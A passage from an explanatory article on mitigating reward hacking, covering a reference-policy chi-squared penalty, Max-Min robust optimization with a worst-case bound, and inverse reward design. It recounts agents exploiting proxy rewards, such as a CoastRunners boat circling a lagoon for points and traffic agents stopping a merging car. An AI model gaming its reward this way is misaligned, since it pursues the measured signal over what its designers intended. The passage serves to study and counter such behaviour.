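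They tested the rule on grid worlds and other small artificial environments, where they generated both rewards and could calculate the angle. Without the rule, the true reward dropped from an earlier peak in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. With the rule, it never dropped, but the agents lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. That is a large loss, given that about four in five cases had no drop even without the rule. The rule makes most sense where a drop would do serious harm.

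### Training against every plausible reward

Another approach starts with a policy that already behaves acceptably, such as one that imitates human drivers. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan call this the reference policy, and their definition of reward hacking in the first section compares an agent with it. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, r, in the situations the reference policy encounters.

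A correlation measured this way gives no information about situations the reference policy never reaches. Pan and colleagues' larger networks did damage through a new behavior, stopping a car that smaller networks had allowed to merge. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan therefore penalize the agent for departing from the reference policy. Their penalty depends on χ², which compares how often the two policies take each action in each state. For each action and state, it divides the squared difference between the two frequencies by the reference policy's frequency.

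Suppose a new policy spends half its time waiting on the ramp and half driving. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time on the ramp, χ² is 0.49²/0.01 + 0.49²/0.99, or about 24. If the reference policy spends 40% of its time there, χ² is about 0.04. The penalty is therefore much larger for behavior that the reference policy rarely shows.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the agent for the worst case. They consider every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the reference policy, and look for the policy that does best under whichever of these rewards is worst for it. They don't have to try the rewards one by one, because they derived a formula for the worst case:

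improvement over the reference policy ≥ r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

Here P is how far the new policy's proxy reward exceeds the reference policy's average, in standard deviations. The improvement in true reward is also measured in standard deviations. Suppose P is 1 and χ² is 2. If r is 0.9, the true reward improves by at least 0.46. If r is 0.4, the formula gives −0.52, so the new policy might be worse than the reference policy even though its proxy reward is higher. The agent can guarantee an improvement of 0 by copying the reference policy.

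Liu and colleagues tested this method, Max-Min, on Pan and colleagues' traffic, COVID and insulin tasks, a tomato-watering grid world, and a language-model task in which the proxy came from a model with 70 million parameters and the true reward from one with 8 billion. They trained each agent with five random seeds. Max-Min had better worst-case results than Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's method, and its true reward was competitive. For the traffic and COVID tasks, Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlations. Max-Min had the highest average and the least variation over a wide range of correlations.

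The worst-case results favor Max-Min partly because it trains on that measure. The sampled rewards are a fairer test, although they also come from the set of rewards the method assumes. Liu and colleagues also tried a version that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did best when that assumption held, but its results got worse when the true reward included features missing from the proxy, the kind of omission Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell warned about.

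The method relies on an acceptable reference policy and a correct value of r. If the real correlation is higher than the designer assumed, the agent will be more cautious than necessary. If it is lower, the guarantee fails and the agent may do worse than the reference policy. Liu and colleagues chose r = 0.3 for traffic and r = 0.9 for insulin because, of the values they tried, these gave the best worst-case results. Choosing r this way avoids using the true reward, but it doesn't show that the chosen value is the real correlation.

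There is also no guarantee for situations the reference policy never reaches, since the true reward there could be anything. A separate network has to recognize these situations. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method's agents still entered some of them because that network had too little training. Training it longer helped, but they suspect it may still miss rare cases. Even if it worked perfectly, the agent would have to avoid anything the reference policy never does, including good new strategies.

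### Treating the written reward as evidence

Another method is inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017. As Liu and colleagues summarize it, the agent infers the intended goal from the written reward and the setting in which it was trained. The idea is that a designer picks a reward because it leads to good behavior in the situations the designer has in mind. The agent should therefore consider every goal that would have made the written reward a sensible choice in those situations.

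Suppose a designer rewards a racing boat for hitting targets, and on all the training tracks the targets lie along the course and never reappear. The designer might want points or might want the boat to finish, and the reward would work equally well for both, so the agent gives each a probability of 50%. It then meets a track with a lagoon like the one in CoastRunners:

| Plan | Value if the goal is points | Value if the goal is finishing | Average |
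|---|---|---|---|
| Circle in the lagoon | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Finish the race | 6 | 10 | 8 |

An agent that took the reward literally would circle, but this one finishes the race because finishing has the higher average. It would also finish if it compared the plans by their worst cases, which are 6 for finishing and 0 for circling.

This method assumes that the designer chose the reward well for the training setting, and that the real goal is among those the agent considers. If finishing is not among them, the agent will circle. The first assumption would have been a problem in the real CoastRunners, where the training setting included the lagoon. OpenAI had simply used the game's own score, but an agent that assumed OpenAI had chosen it with the lagoon in mind would have had good reason to conclude that OpenAI wanted it to circle.

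According to Pan and colleagues, Hadfield-Menell's team showed that the method could reduce reward hacking in a 10 × 10 grid world where a sensor gave incorrect readings during testing. City traffic is much more complex, and an agent there would have to consider far more possible goals.

*Expectation Alignment* (2024) addresses another way the inference can go wrong. People may be mistaken about what the agent can do, and write a reward that would work if they were right. The method takes such mistakes into account and asks the user questions to find out what they intended. The answers give the agent information about the goal beyond the original reward, but the user has to be able to answer correctly.
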